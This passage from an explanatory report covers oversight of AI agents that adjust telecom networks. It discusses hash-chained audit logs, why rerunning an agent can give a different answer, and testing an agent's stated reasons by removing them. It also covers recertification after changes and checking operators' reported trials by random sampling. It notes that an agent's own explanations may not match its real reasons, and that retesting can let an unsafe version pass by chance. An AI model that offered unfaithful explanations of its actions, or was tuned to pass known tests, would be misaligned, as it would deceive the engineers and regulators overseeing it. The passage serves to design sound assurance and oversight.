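H is a function whose output changes completely if a single character of its input changes. Editing one entry therefore invalidates every later fingerprint. The operator could still recompute the whole chain, so it should send the latest fingerprint to a regulator or auditor each day. This protects entries only after the executor has written them, so it can't reveal an event that the executor never recorded.

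### Why a rerun may give a different answer

An investigator who feeds the recorded inputs to the same model may not get the same decision, because agents' answers vary between runs, sometimes even with random sampling switched off.

One reason is that computers round numbers as they add them. In common computer arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. A busy server may group its calculations differently from a quiet one. If two fragments of text are almost equally likely, a difference this small can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the text may then change too. The supplier may also have withdrawn the old model version by the time anyone investigates.

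Tool calls also complicate a rerun. Querying the live network would return today's measurements, so the investigator has to supply the recorded replies instead. If the model makes a query it didn't make the first time, there is no recorded reply. A digital twin set to the network's earlier state could generate a reply, provided the operator saved that state.

Reruns can still show how typical a decision was. If the agent makes the same bad tilt change in 90 of 100 reruns, the mistake is probably systematic, and engineers can look for its cause. If it does so in 2 of 100, the operator has found a rare error that testing could easily have missed. The network verifier and the executor are ordinary software, so an investigator should get exactly the same result from rerunning them.

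### What the agent's own explanation is worth

Ericsson's warning about models' explanations applies to the reasons an agent gives after an outage as well as those it writes before acting. If asked why it changed the tilt, the agent might cite interference because that is a common reason for such changes.

An investigator can test an agent's stated reason by removing it. Suppose the agent says it changed the antenna tilt because of interference from a neighbouring cell. The investigator replaces the interference readings with normal ones and reruns the case 50 times. If the agent still makes the change in 46 of the reruns, interference probably wasn't the reason. If it makes the change in only 3, the explanation has some support, although the agent may also have relied on something it didn't mention.

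The agent's explanations are therefore useful as leads. An operator reporting to a regulator should separate what the records establish, such as the age of the interference report, from what the agent said about itself.

### When something changes after certification

Sifakis and his co-authors point out that certification traditionally assumes a product stays the same after it passes. For example, the TM Forum certificate *NOSSIS Suite* records that a set of network management programs from Portugal Telecom's innovation arm completed an assessment in October 2012. It gives the version of the product (2.0) and of the TM Forum framework that the assessors used (12), so a customer with version 3.0 would know that the certificate didn't cover it.

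A network agent has many more parts that can change. Its supplier may replace the model, engineers may rewrite its instructions every few weeks, and the network changes every day. If every change cancelled the certificate, the agent would almost never have a valid one, but keeping the certificate through all of them would mean it soon no longer described the system accurately.

The assurance case offers a way out, because each change affects only some of its sub-claims.

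| Change | Sub-claims in doubt | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| New language model or instructions | Changes rarely remove coverage | All 3,000 trials |
| New executor software | The limits hold, and the executor undoes bad changes | Tests at each limit, and the drills |
| New type of antenna | All four | Comparison of the requested and actual tilt, then trials and drills with that antenna |
| New building or base station nearby | Changes rarely remove coverage | Trials in that area on an updated map |

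Adding a sentence to an agent's instructions requires the same trials as changing its model, because nobody can reliably predict from the wording how much the agent's behaviour will change. At ten minutes per trial on 50 copies of the network, 3,000 trials take ten hours, so engineers could run them overnight. Until the agent passes, it can keep proposing tilt changes for an engineer to approve.

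Suppliers sometimes update a model without changing its name. The operator can ask for notice of updates in its contract. It can also give the agent the same set of problems every day and look for a shift in the answers.

Repeated retesting makes it more likely that an unsafe agent will pass by chance. An agent with a 1 in 1,000 chance of making a harmful change in each trial has about a 5% chance of completing 3,000 trials without one. If engineers test 20 such versions and keep any that pass, there is about a 64% chance that at least one will pass (1 − 0.95²⁰). The operator should therefore disclose every failed attempt along with the pass, and use new trials each time so that engineers can't adjust the agent to fit the old ones.

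### Who should do the assessing?

The EU AI Act lets providers assess their own systems for critical infrastructure. The operator's engineers know the network, have the data, and can repeat the trials overnight, while an outside assessor might need weeks. But the operator also chooses the tests and may have already announced a launch date, and outsiders can't see the results it leaves out.

TM Forum's existing validation of autonomy levels falls in between. Only evaluators who have completed TM Forum's training may carry out the assessments and submit them for validation, according to Fierce Network's *TM Forum launches first industry validation for autonomous network progress*. At the time, 13 member companies had completed it, including IBM, which sells software and consulting to operators.

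TelecomTV's *Asia leads the way towards the autonomous, AI-native telco* (2026) reports that Level 4 validations rose within a year from 15 at six providers to 53 at 20. The increase might reflect better networks, more interest in the label, or lenient evaluators, and the count alone isn't enough to tell which. Lupo himself told TelecomTV, "You can be at Level 4 autonomy, but not trusted."

TelecomTV doesn't say who will assess operators for the new governance certification. Accenture helped to create it, and TM Forum says Accenture's head of responsible AI has joined the board that oversees the forum's work on AI and data. If Accenture's consultants also prepared operators for the assessment, the company would gain from a standard that its clients could pass with its help, which would be a good reason to have someone outside the company decide who passes.

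An independent assessor still has a financial reason to please the operator, who usually pays and can choose another firm next time. BSI cites research in which 67% of business leaders said they would trust AI tools more if an outside organisation had validated them. That shows demand for BSI's services, but not that validated tools work better. An assessor who knows little about radio networks could also miss a weakness that the operator's own engineers would find quickly.

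It seems best for the operator to run the thousands of trials and save the raw results, and for the assessor to check a random sample of them. If the operator has misreported 5% of its results, checking 60 gives a 95% chance of finding at least one misreported result (1 − 0.95⁶⁰). The assessor should work from the saved state of the network, since a rerun could differ even if the operator reported the original result accurately.

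Random checks won't reveal tests that the operator never ran, so the assessor should also write some trials that the operator hasn't seen and try to refute the assurance case. Customers and regulators need different amounts of detail. A hospital could receive the list of permissions that affect its links, the error counts and a promise of notice when the agent changes. A regulator investigating an outage needs the full records, which contain too much about the network's weak points to publish.
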